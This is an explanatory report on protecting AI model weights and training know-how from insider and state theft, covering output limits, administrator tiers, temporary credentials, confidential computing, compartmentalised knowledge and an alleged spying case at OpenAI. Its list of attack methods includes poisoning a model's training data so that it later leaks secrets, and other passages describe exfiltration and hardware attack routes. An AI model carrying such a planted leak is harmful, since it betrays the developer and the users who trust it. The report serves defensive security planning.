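A security team should still plan for the possibility of heavy compression. Under a ceiling of 1 per cent of the model's size a year, a thief could take out a model compressed 16-fold in about six years, and one compressed 100-fold in one year. RAND's tenfold allowance therefore looks like a minimum. To make stealing a model compressed 100-fold take at least ten years, a developer would need a ceiling of 0.1 per cent. For a 1 TB model, that is 1 GB a year, shared among everyone who runs their own code.

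Network limits also don't stop an insider from walking out with a storage drive, which is why RAND combined them with physical searches and rules about devices. Brown and colleagues tested a hidden mark in the weights that records where a copy came from, which might discourage such an insider. If every authorised copy carried a different mark, investigators could tell which one had leaked. The mark survived a short period of further training, but the team didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

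### What developers have put in place

Anthropic has described its output limits in more detail than most developers. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The company considered these limits more experimental than its other new controls, many of which followed established practice elsewhere. Setting them up had already required it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which made suspicious transfers easier to notice. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would struggle to remove a model before someone noticed, and said it might eventually have to move the weights to isolated networks.

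Anthropic also implemented its earlier plans for temporary, jointly approved access, with permissions that expire automatically. This meets RAND's ban on persistent access more convincingly than a permission that people renew every few months. But Anthropic didn't publish the output limit or the number of people who could request access, so outsiders can't compare either with RAND's figures. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, which matters because even a low limit offers little protection if important systems are exempt from it.

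Developers already offer outsiders something close to the reviewed functions. RAND counted fine-tuning by customers among the normal uses of a public AI service. The customer supplies training examples, the developer's servers adjust the model, and the customer uses the result without receiving the weights. People can therefore do useful training work without access to the weights. A developer's own researchers may not be able to manage with the same service, though, since they often want to change the training method as well as the examples.

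For SL5, RAND proposed going further, with sealed hardware that could run and fine-tune a model but could not release its weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no working version. Designers would have to settle difficult questions, such as how much freedom to give researchers and how to copy a model between devices when demand rises.

### The dispute over numbers

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks.

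Part of this disagreement may come from counting different kinds of access. RAND's cap on people who can make copies is 20, already in the low tens, but its cap on people who can run code behind an output limit is 100. An expert who wants 20 people and one who wants 100 could both accept that arrangement. RAND similarly said that better interfaces could greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity.

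Experts also disagreed about limiting the interfaces' output. Some considered output limits extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely harm that work. Research since 2024 has strengthened the case that limits can slow a theft, but it has done little to settle how much they slow legitimate work.

No developer appears to have published a measurement of how much research it lost by restricting access to its weights. Anthropic said that stricter reviews of code changes, a related set of controls, did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because AI handled some of the routine reviewing. It gave no figures, and reviewing code differs from taking away a researcher's usual tools. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. Its experts disagreed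 most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

The amount of work lost by restricting access to the weights depends on how researchers use the model, as well as on how many are restricted. Suppose 200 researchers can read the weights today. Of these, 120 only ever send the model text, 50 could manage with reviewed functions, and 30 need to run their own code or work in an isolated room. If the 120 lose no working time, the 50 lose 5 per cent and the 30 lose 20 per cent, the company loses the equivalent of 8.5 researchers, or about 4 per cent of the group.

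Suppose instead that the company builds no new interfaces and takes access away from all but 20 people. Of the 80 who need more than text, 60 can no longer do their work. Both approaches shorten the list of people with access, but the company loses seven times as much with the second.

A developer could replace these guesses with data by moving one team to the new interfaces for a few months. It could record how long people wait for approval, how much of their quota they use and which experiments they abandon. The abandoned experiments would probably be the most informative, because people may stay under a quota either because it is generous or because they have stopped trying anything ambitious.

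### Whether a smaller group becomes a bigger target

One objection to cutting access is that it makes each remaining person a more valuable target for spies. If 500 people can copy the weights, a foreign agency has little reason to single out any one of them. If only 20 can, the agency may focus all its effort on them, and they and their families may face more pressure.

The objection has some merit when the attacker has limited resources. Suppose an agency can approach ten people without being noticed, and each approach has an independent 2 per cent chance of success. Its chance of recruiting at least one person is about 18 per cent, whether 500 people have access or 20. Cutting the group to five helps only if the agency can't use the time it saves. If it can use that time to study each of the five more closely and double its chance with each, its overall chance is again about 18 per cent.

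But cutting access also reduces risks other than spying. A smaller group is less likely to contain someone who decides to steal without outside encouragement, and it has fewer accounts for an outside hacker to steal.

A company can protect 20 people far better than 500. For staff with direct access to the weights, RAND's SL4 measures include a programme modelled on the one the US government uses to check the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons, with help from counterintelligence agencies if possible. SL5 adds personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material. The company could also avoid publicising who has access to the weights, although colleagues will usually know.

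It can also make each member less useful to a spy agency. If copying the weights takes two people, the agency in the example would have to recruit both, and its chance of recruiting at least two people in ten approaches is under 2 per cent. A researcher who can send out only 17 MB a month has little to offer an agency that wants a whole model.

The objection is therefore strongest against a company that shortens the list of people with access but still lets each of them take everything. Limiting how much each person can take, and how long their access lasts, doesn't concentrate power in the same way. A company that does both will still have a few people who can approve or make full copies, and it should expect a capable state to look for them first.

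## How far can credentials and administrator rights be cut?

Allowing only 20 people to copy the weights achieves little if 40 others can grant that permission. The people who can grant it seldom work with models themselves. They include the identity administrators, build-system maintainers and server administrators described earlier, as well as anyone who manages encryption keys and can let another person decrypt a stored copy. A developer therefore has to reduce the number of people who can grant access as well as the number who have it.

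Role names are a poor guide to who holds those rights. The most powerful role in Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud service for managing accounts, is Global Administrator. But TrustedSec, a security consultancy, points out that a Privileged Role Administrator can decide who becomes a Global Administrator, and a Privileged Authentication Administrator can control how Global Administrators sign in. A company with four Global Administrators and ten more people in the other two roles has 14 people who could take full control.

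### Administrator tiers

Wavestone's *Enterprise Access Model (1/2)* describes the three-tier model that companies have historically used to secure networks that run on Active Directory. Tier 0 contains the systems that control all the others, such as the servers that check passwords. Tier 1 contains ordinary servers and business applications, and Tier 2 contains employees' computers. Tier 0 is the most powerful, so the numbering runs opposite to that of the insider tiers described earlier.

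Under this model, administrators never use a Tier 0 credential on a lower-tier machine. Signing in can leave a reusable credential in a computer's memory, where anyone who controls the computer may be able to take it. Suppose an identity administrator uses their most powerful account to fix a printer problem on a recruiter's laptop. If the recruiter is malicious and has administrator rights on that laptop, every account in the company is at risk. Tier 0 administrators therefore do their Tier 0 work from a separate account on a separate, locked-down computer, and read their email with an ordinary account. NIST's Special Publication 800-171, which RAND's SL3 measures include, also requires administrators to use ordinary accounts for ordinary work.

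The separation has to cover software too. If a Tier 1 server controls a backup program on a Tier 0 server, the people who run the Tier 1 server effectively have Tier 0 access.

Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* replaces the tiers with three planes. The control plane decides who can access what, the management plane deploys and configures systems, and the data and workload plane contains the applications and data the business depends on. Nobody should be able to control a higher plane from a lower one. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* puts AI models in the data and workload plane, so an AI developer's most valuable asset is in the lowest plane, under two layers of administrators. The identity administrator works in the control plane, and the build-system maintainer works in the management plane.

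The newer design also covers AI agents that have their own accounts. An agent that can approve access requests would belong in the control plane, along with anyone who can change its instructions. The design does not cover physical access, so a developer needs separate controls for data-centre technicians.

The top group can be very small. In a December 2024 directive, CISA told US federal agencies to have at least two and at most eight Global Administrators, and to give other privileged users narrower roles. According to Tenable's *MS.AAD.7.1v1*, a guide to checking this rule, Microsoft recommends fewer than five, but agencies may need up to eight for emergencies and some routine operations. The limit is the same for agencies of any size, so a developer with 2,000 employees would struggle to justify 50 Global Administrators.

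However, capping the number of people in one role doesn't limit how many others can obtain its powers. CISA lists eight highly privileged roles as a starting point for agencies. The list includes Privileged Role Administrator but not Privileged Authentication Administrator, whose holders control how Global Administrators sign in. A developer would do better to count everyone with a path to the top role in its access graph.

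### Temporary access, step by step

Most administrators need their strongest rights only occasionally. Suppose an engineer has to repair a server that holds the weights. With temporary access, the repair would go as follows:

1. The engineer requests access to that server, explains the fault and asks for two hours.
2. A second person who understands the work checks the request and approves it.
3. A program called a credential broker issues a credential that works only for this engineer, this server and these two hours.
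4. The engineer makes the repair while the system records each command in a log that the engineer can't alter.
5. The credential expires, and the engineer has to make a new request to get back in.

Programs can get access the same way. *Decoupling Identity from Access* (2025) describes brokers for build systems and recommends credentials that are tied to one job, last for minutes and don't work outside the approved task. A thief who finds one in an old log file can't use it because it has expired.

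Temporary access gives less protection against the engineer who requested it. Copying a 1 TB model over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes, so a two-hour session is long enough to copy it unless an output limit also applies. The engineer could also use the session to create a second account to use later, so the temporary credential should exclude the right to create accounts, keys or permissions. The broker also needs Tier 0 protection, because anyone who controls it can issue credentials to themselves.

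RAND's security levels indirectly require progress towards temporary access. Nevo and colleagues tied each level up to SL4 to a stage of CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, a guide to checking every request instead of trusting anyone already on the network. *Zero Trust Maturity Identity Pillar*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes what each stage means for access.

| RAND level | CISA stage | How people get access |
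|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Traditional | Permanent access with periodic review |
| SL2 | Initial | Access that expires, with automated review |
| SL3 | Advanced | Access for a particular need and session, limited to certain actions and resources |
| SL4 | Optimal | Automated access at the moment of need, with only the permissions required |

RAND applies these stages to the company's whole network, so they cover the identity administrators who are not covered by its caps on weight access. A company at SL2 should already give administrators permissions that expire.

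Ordinary companies are far from this. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), based on thousands of the monitoring company's customers, found that about 30 per cent of AWS user accounts with active access keys had a key more than three years old, up from 20 per cent in 2023. Build systems are improving. Among organisations that use GitHub's build service with AWS, 54 per cent now rely only on short-lived credentials, up from 37 per cent in 2024. The share is 22 per cent for Google's cloud and 5 per cent for Microsoft's.

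### Service accounts and unused permissions

A service account is an account that a program uses. An engineer who knows its key can act as the program, and the log will show the program's name, which can help an insider hide. CISA's directive bans permanent assignments to highly privileged roles but exempts service accounts and emergency accounts, so a company could comply and still have many powerful credentials that never expire.

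Service accounts also outnumber people. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) counted 209 million accounts and other identities in its customers' clouds in 2023, of which about 174 million belonged to software. Forty per cent of the software identities had been inactive for 90 days, down from 80 per cent a year earlier. More than half of all identities could use every permission on every resource in their organisation's cloud, but people and programs used only 2 per cent of the permissions they held.

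Microsoft sold the product that collected these figures, and its customers may not be typical. But an academic study, *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026), found a similar gap when it compared the code of 789 open-source cloud applications with the permissions their developers had given them. On average, the applications had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. Almost 19 per cent had unneeded permissions that could let an attacker escalate privileges.

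The average overstates how widespread the problem was, because just over half the applications had no excess permissions. Much of the excess came from programmers who used a wildcard, a symbol that grants a whole family of permissions. A single wildcard for Amazon's file storage service grants 106. Programmers who wrote one policy for a whole application granted about 96 times as many permissions as it needed, compared with 3.6 times for those who wrote a separate policy for each function. An AI developer could therefore remove a lot of unnecessary access by banning wildcards and shared policies near the weights, with little effect on anyone's work.

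Removing every unused permission would go too far. Microsoft measured which permissions people and programs used, whereas Yeboah-Duako and Datta estimated which ones the code needed. The right to restore the identity system from a backup, for example, may go unused for years and still be essential. Before removing a permission, a developer should ask the permission's owner what it is for and be able to restore it quickly if something breaks.

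### How cloud operators exclude their own staff

Many developers run their models in other companies' data centres, where they can't decide who becomes an administrator. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tries to solve this with its Nitro System, which runs customers' workloads on servers that AWS staff can't log in to. AWS says even its most privileged staff can maintain these servers only through a fixed set of commands, none of which lets them read customers' data.

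*AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* (Liguori) lists seven claims that AWS asked the security company NCC Group to review, including that staff have no way to log in and that servers run only tested and signed software. In *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the review, Redford and Kuan (2023) found no gap in the design that would undermine the claims. They also wrote that staff allowed to use the maintenance commands have credentials that expire quickly, and that quotas limit how many machines each operator can affect in a given period.

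But Redford and Kuan reviewed only the system's design. They interviewed senior Nitro engineers and read AWS's documents, but did no hands-on testing. They didn't assess physical security, the specialised Nitro cards or the hypervisor (the software that separates customers who share a machine). They also said they couldn't confirm that AWS had built the system as described.

AWS has since added stronger evidence about part of the hypervisor. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi describes a component that AWS has mathematically proved keeps customers isolated from one another. The proof covers the main operations for starting, running and shutting down a customer's virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware works correctly. The component runs on servers with AWS's general-purpose Graviton5 processors, but large AI models mostly run on other kinds of chips.

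Someone at AWS also has to be able to change the maintenance commands, and if one programmer could do this alone, they could add a command that reads customers' data. According to AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access*, several people must review and approve any such change for Kubernetes, a service that manages groups of servers. NCC Group reviewed that design too.

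The Nitro claims don't cover everywhere a developer might keep its weights. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021 AWS accidentally gave a standard policy for its support service permission to read stored files. AWS had meant the policy to reveal only information about the files, not their contents. A developer can guard against such mistakes by encrypting its stored weights with a key the cloud company can't use.

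### Confidential computing

Encrypting stored files doesn't protect the weights while a model is running, because the processor has to decrypt them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor encrypts the memory that a customer's software uses, and the people who run the machine never get the keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection to AI chips, covering the weights in the main processor, in the AI chip's memory and on the connections between chips.

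The developer also needs to check the server that will receive the weights. Before the weights are sent, the server's chips produce a signed statement of the software they have loaded, which is called attestation. The developer compares this statement with its list of approved software and releases the key to the weights only if the two match. If a cloud administrator had added a program to copy the weights, the statement would not match the list and the developer would not release the key.

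Attestation protects the developer from the cloud company's staff, but it gives more power to some of the developer's own staff. If a build-system maintainer can put a hidden copying function into approved software, that software will still pass the check. So will any program that someone with the right access adds to the approved list. People with either kind of access belong in the developer's top tier unless other people have to review their changes.

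RAND recommends confidential computing as an urgent priority and requires it at SL4 where it is available.

### When someone holds the hardware

A technician can open a server as well as try to log in to it. In 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two practical attacks on confidential computing. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use a device fitted between a server's memory and its main board. The attacks work partly because current processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way each time. This leaves patterns that an attacker can exploit, and fixing the problem requires new hardware.

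*TEE Anchor* treats well-guarded data centres as more resistant because an attacker has to install the device. Guards make this harder for outsiders, but they let technicians in. A technician would still need the device, the skill to use it and enough time alone with the right machine. An escort or a tamper alarm could prevent the technician from getting that time, and AI help wouldn't change that.

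The chips' signed statement, called an attestation, doesn't show where the server is, either. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that attestation doesn't tie a machine to a particular cloud company. A genuine chip running approved software could be in a guarded data center or in a building an attacker controls. A developer could reduce this risk by releasing keys only to processors whose identity numbers the cloud company has confirmed.

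This leaves the dispute over cloud staff in Anthropic's policy partly open. Nitro's design is good evidence that a technician who tries to log in would fail, but NCC Group didn't examine what a technician could do by opening the machine. A cloud company can limit how many people get that chance. AWS removes an employee's data-centre access as soon as their work no longer requires it, even if they stay with the company, according to its paper *Nitro System security in context*.

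### Measuring progress

A developer could track its progress with a few figures. The example below returns to the company where 85 people have a documented path to reading the weights or controlling who can read them. It assumes that all 85 start with standing access.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in tier 4, who can read or copy the weights | 60 | 35 |
| People in tier 5, who control access | 25 | 10 |
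| People who can reach the weights alone | 60 | 4 |
| Hours of usable access a month, added up over everyone | 62,050 | 3,084 |
| Average time to remove access after a role change | 12 days | 1 day |

Standing access gives each person about 730 hours a month, so 85 people have 62,050 hours between them. After the cuts, four people keep standing access and 41 engineers get four hours a month each. Total hours fall by 95 per cent, but those four people account for almost 95 per cent of what is left. Halving the engineers' hours would barely change the total, so the company should look next at the four people with standing access.

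When a company is slow to remove access, its insider tiers include people who no longer need that access. If five people a month leave jobs that needed access, and removal takes 12 days on average, about two people will have leftover access at any time. The company should record the longest delay as well as the average, since one forgotten account could stay open for years.

Companies can also improve these figures without improving security. If software approves every request automatically, standing access falls to zero in the table, but everyone can still get in whenever they want. Recording how often reviewers refuse or question requests would help expose this.

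### Who recovers the system when it fails

Some powerful access has to remain. If the identity system fails, staff may be unable to sign in to repair it, and the approval software may fail with it. A company with only one top administrator could also lock itself out if that person lost their credential, which is a good reason for CISA's minimum of two.

Microsoft recommends two permanently assigned emergency accounts. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues against permanent emergency permissions. It proposes emergency accounts that start with no permissions and can only request temporary access, which several people must approve and which immediately alerts the security team. This works when a model server breaks, but not when the approval system does. A developer could use temporary access for most emergencies and keep permanent access only for failures of the identity system.

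Even permanent emergency access doesn't have to let anyone act alone. A company can split a recovery key into five parts so that any two of them can restore it. Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency and a 1 per cent chance of being willing to misuse the key, all independently.

| Who can recover the system | Chance that nobody can | Chance that enough holders would misuse it |
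|---|---|---|
| Either of two people | 1% | 2% |
| Two people together | 19% | 0.01% |
| Any two of five people | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Five holders who can't act alone are safer than two who can, because they reduce the risk of both lockout and misuse. The smallest group is therefore not always the best, and it is often better to limit the number of people who can act alone than the number with any access. The advantage shrinks if the holders are close friends or report to the same manager, because one person may then be able to persuade or pressure another.

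The alternative is to have no emergency route and accept some losses. AWS designed Nitro without a procedure for bypassing its protections, and Redford and Kuan noted that a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. Customers can usually restart their work on another server. At SL5, RAND would also rule out any way to recover a lost encryption key. A developer could lose a model permanently unless it kept another copy under a different key, and that copy would need the same protection.

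An identity system is harder to give up than a server or a single copy of a model. If it fails completely, someone has to decide who the administrators are before any software can check their credentials.

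## Can access tiers cover knowledge that people carry in their heads?

An AI developer can cancel a departing administrator's rights the same day, but a departing researcher still knows how the company trains its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's framework to this kind of knowledge, call it algorithmic insights, meaning the new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems noticeably better or cheaper. Tiers based only on who can reach the weights leave out most of this knowledge.

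### How insights differ from weights

Some insights improve training, such as a better way of choosing data. Others improve a model after its main training or make the finished model run faster. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times its rivals' computing power to match their performance.

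A thief who has the weights can run the model straight away. Using a stolen insight takes computing power, data and skilled staff, but the thief can apply it to every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training models on human feedback. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication could have made all its own models more useful.

Insights can also be tiny. A 300-word description of a training method takes up about 2 KB, so someone could send it out in under 20 seconds even under the 400 KB-an-hour output limit that RAND suggested for weights. They could also describe it over the phone. Important insights can be small too. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough that workshop participants thought an idea like it could leak in a conversation at a party.

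A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody is likely to memorise, so ordinary controls on files still help protect it. Ideas that a person can learn once and repeat are much harder to protect.

### What RAND's experts thought attackers could do

The study drew on 20 experts. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco, and ten contributed separately. The team also held longer interviews with eight experts.

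The researchers identified 44 attack methods, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones are:

- drawing information out of people in apparently innocent conversation
- obtaining it from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding recorders or cameras inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets

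The experts considered several of the 44 methods feasible even for OC1, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. These included using exposed credentials, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking staff and getting information from former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that these methods work mainly because of human and process failures at the developer rather than the attacker's technical sophistication.

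Knowledge that people carry in their heads is a good reason to base tiers on exposure, meaning what a person has read, heard or worked on, plus what they could still look up. An insider who already knows a training method doesn't need any hacking skill to pass it on. If an amateur can learn the method by befriending someone who knows it, a developer needs to know which employees know it.

Skill still matters in some cases. Drawing secrets out of a careful person takes social skill, and an insider who overhears a technical discussion may not understand which part is valuable. Recording the discussion makes this lack of understanding less of a problem, because the insider can give the recording to an expert or an AI model to interpret.

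The evidence for the finding is fairly weak. The experts answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible, and the team converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore shows that many experts thought an attack could work, not how often it would work. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix doesn't contain them. Only one of the 20 participants specialised in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how secrets leak than how secrecy affects research.

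### Who may know what at each level

The study defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each meant to stop the operational capacity with the same number. The levels rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which divides sensitive knowledge into parts and lets people learn only the parts they need for their work.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, needs to know how the recipe performs with different kinds of data.

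At **ISL1**, the company secures its accounts and encrypts its messages but has no compartments, so any employee who can sign in can read the full recipe. Chen opens the training team's files and finds her answer.

At **ISL2**, managers share sensitive work only with people who need it. Chen can't open the files, so her manager asks the training team's leader, who gives Chen a summary. She learns how the results vary with the data, but not the recipe. What she learns depends on the team leader's judgement, since no software controls what the leader tells her.

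**ISL3** makes the compartments formal by giving each one a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. A researcher inside the training compartment writes a summary for Chen that leaves out the techniques. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged material before. Chen still has only partial knowledge, but the company now has a record of what she received.

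At ISL4, no single insider should be able to obtain all of the company's insights. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and two authorised people must approve Chen's summary. Her copy carries a unique mark, and software tracks the documents she bases on it. The company also plants slightly different versions of sensitive recipes so that it can trace a leaked version to its source. This could work even when someone repeats a recipe from memory, as long as they include the altered detail.

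At ISL5, people can work in only one of the most sensitive compartments at a time and may have to wait before moving to another. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical material. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff deliver it on a storage device. Nobody may discuss the recipe outside the secure area, even in private.

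Compartments work best for knowledge that can be divided. Suppose a company splits a recipe into four parts, and a spy has an independent 10 per cent chance of obtaining each. The chance of getting all four is only 0.01 per cent, but the chance of getting at least one is about 34 per cent. If one part accounts for most of the value, splitting the recipe achieves little. An idea that fits into two sentences can't usefully be split, so the company can only limit how many people hear it.

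### What compartments cost

Somebody also has to put the parts together, and a research director choosing what to train next probably needs at least an outline of every part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people in a single compartment is particularly difficult in AI research because researchers often combine ideas from several areas.

They expect ISL1 and ISL2 to be cheap, ISL3 to cause noticeable friction, and ISL4 and ISL5 to change how a company operates. ISL4 includes approval for foreign travel, reviews of publications and searches of people leaving secure workspaces. ISL5 bans remote work on protected insights and may require staff to live on site. It also limits some insights to people with one country's security clearance, which would exclude many foreign researchers.

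The study doesn't estimate how much research these rules would prevent. As a rough illustration, if researchers send 50 questions a week between compartments and each takes three hours to answer, the work would occupy almost four people full-time. That doesn't include questions people decide aren't worth the wait, or questions Chen would have thought of only if she had seen the recipe.

Compartments can also make it harder for employees to notice danger, because someone who knows one part of a project may not realise that the whole is unsafe. ISL2 includes protection for whistleblowers, but employees can't report problems they don't know about.

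The experts generally agreed that security was needed and that strict security would be expensive. They disagreed about when the protection was worth the expense.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their list of attack methods, which includes recorders hidden in conference rooms, on 20 July 2026. About ten weeks later, OpenAI found such a recorder in one of its offices. The company confirmed the discovery, reported it to the FBI and fired an engineer, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI also said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

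The rest of the case against him consists of allegations. The criminal complaint describes a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. The room had no camera when someone installed the device, but footage from elsewhere in the office allegedly shows the engineer near the room about six times in September. After OpenAI added a camera, it allegedly recorded him coming in and checking behind the television. The complaint also describes a second recorder in a bag he had left in another room.

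Prosecutors also allege links to Saudi Arabia. A court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) alleges that the engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to the country. AsiaOne also reports that he often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to hire him for an AI startup there. Agents arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

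A judge initially ordered him held without bail as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). He was out on bond by late November, and his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). The contacts may suggest a motive, but they don't establish that anyone asked him to plant a recorder. The complaint doesn't explain what he planned to do with the recordings.

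If the allegations are true, he needed a way into the building, a few minutes in a room he had no authority to enter, and some idea of who met there, but he didn't need permission to access the weights. A recruiter could have done the same, despite being in the lowest of the five illustrative tiers, which measure paths to the weights.

An access graph for knowledge therefore has to include rooms as well as computers. Executive conference rooms deserve particular attention because people there may discuss work from several compartments. A recorder could capture information that the company keeps separate everywhere else.

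RAND's security level ISL3 should stop insiders, but some of the measures most relevant to a hidden recorder appear only at ISL4, such as banning outside devices from secure areas and using soundproof rooms for the most sensitive discussions. A developer that wants protection from its own staff may need to adopt some of those measures before it reaches ISL4, at least for a few rooms.

### What a tier for knowledge has to record

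A permission list shows what people can open today. To assign tiers for knowledge, a developer would also have to record who has learned each important insight, when, and how much they know. The table shows how the two records could differ for one training recipe.

| Person | Current permission | What the person may know |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher on the training team | Full recipe | Full recipe, including recent changes |
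| Researcher who changed teams a year ago | None | Full recipe as it was a year ago |
| Researcher on the data team | Summary | Summary, plus anything colleagues have mentioned |
| Executive | None | Outline of this recipe and several others |
| Former employee | None | Full recipe as it was when they left |
| Recruiter with an internal AI assistant | None | Anything the assistant has revealed |

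The number of people who know an insight can keep growing even if the permission list stays the same length. Suppose 40 people work with a recipe, and each year ten of them leave the company and ten new people replace them. After three years, the list still has 40 names, but 70 people have learned the recipe. If the company improves the recipe so quickly that knowledge more than 18 months old is of little use, about 15 of the 30 former employees still have useful knowledge. The record therefore needs to include each person's name and the dates when they had access.

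A developer has few ways to control what former employees do with their knowledge. ISL2 calls for cancelling their accounts, recovering devices, confirming that they have returned or deleted company data, and reminding them of their confidentiality agreements. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that many former employees may not realise which parts of their knowledge are proprietary. California, where several leading developers are based, also generally prevents employers from enforcing agreements not to work for a competitor. The company has more control before someone leaves, when it can limit what each person learns and stop inviting people who have resigned to meetings about new methods.

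Internal AI tools further complicate the record because a coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may show an employee material from projects they can't open themselves. The developer can reduce this risk by making the assistant search with the employee's permissions. That won't help if the developer has trained the assistant on restricted documents, because the model may reveal their contents to any user. Such a model should be available only to people cleared for everything sensitive in its training data.

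An employee with an AI agent could also learn far more from a shared code repository than before, without any new permissions. AsiaOne cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated projects, because most of the code was in one shared repository. Its size and complexity may once have deterred people from searching it, but AI agents can now do so. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, restricted repositories and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights or all of the company's code.

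No record of exposure will be complete, because a developer can log who opened a document or attended a meeting but not everything colleagues tell each other over lunch. The developer could ask team leaders to correct the record every few months and assume that people who work closely together know much of the same material. A spy could also use the record to choose whom to approach, so the developer should restrict access to it as tightly as access to the insights.
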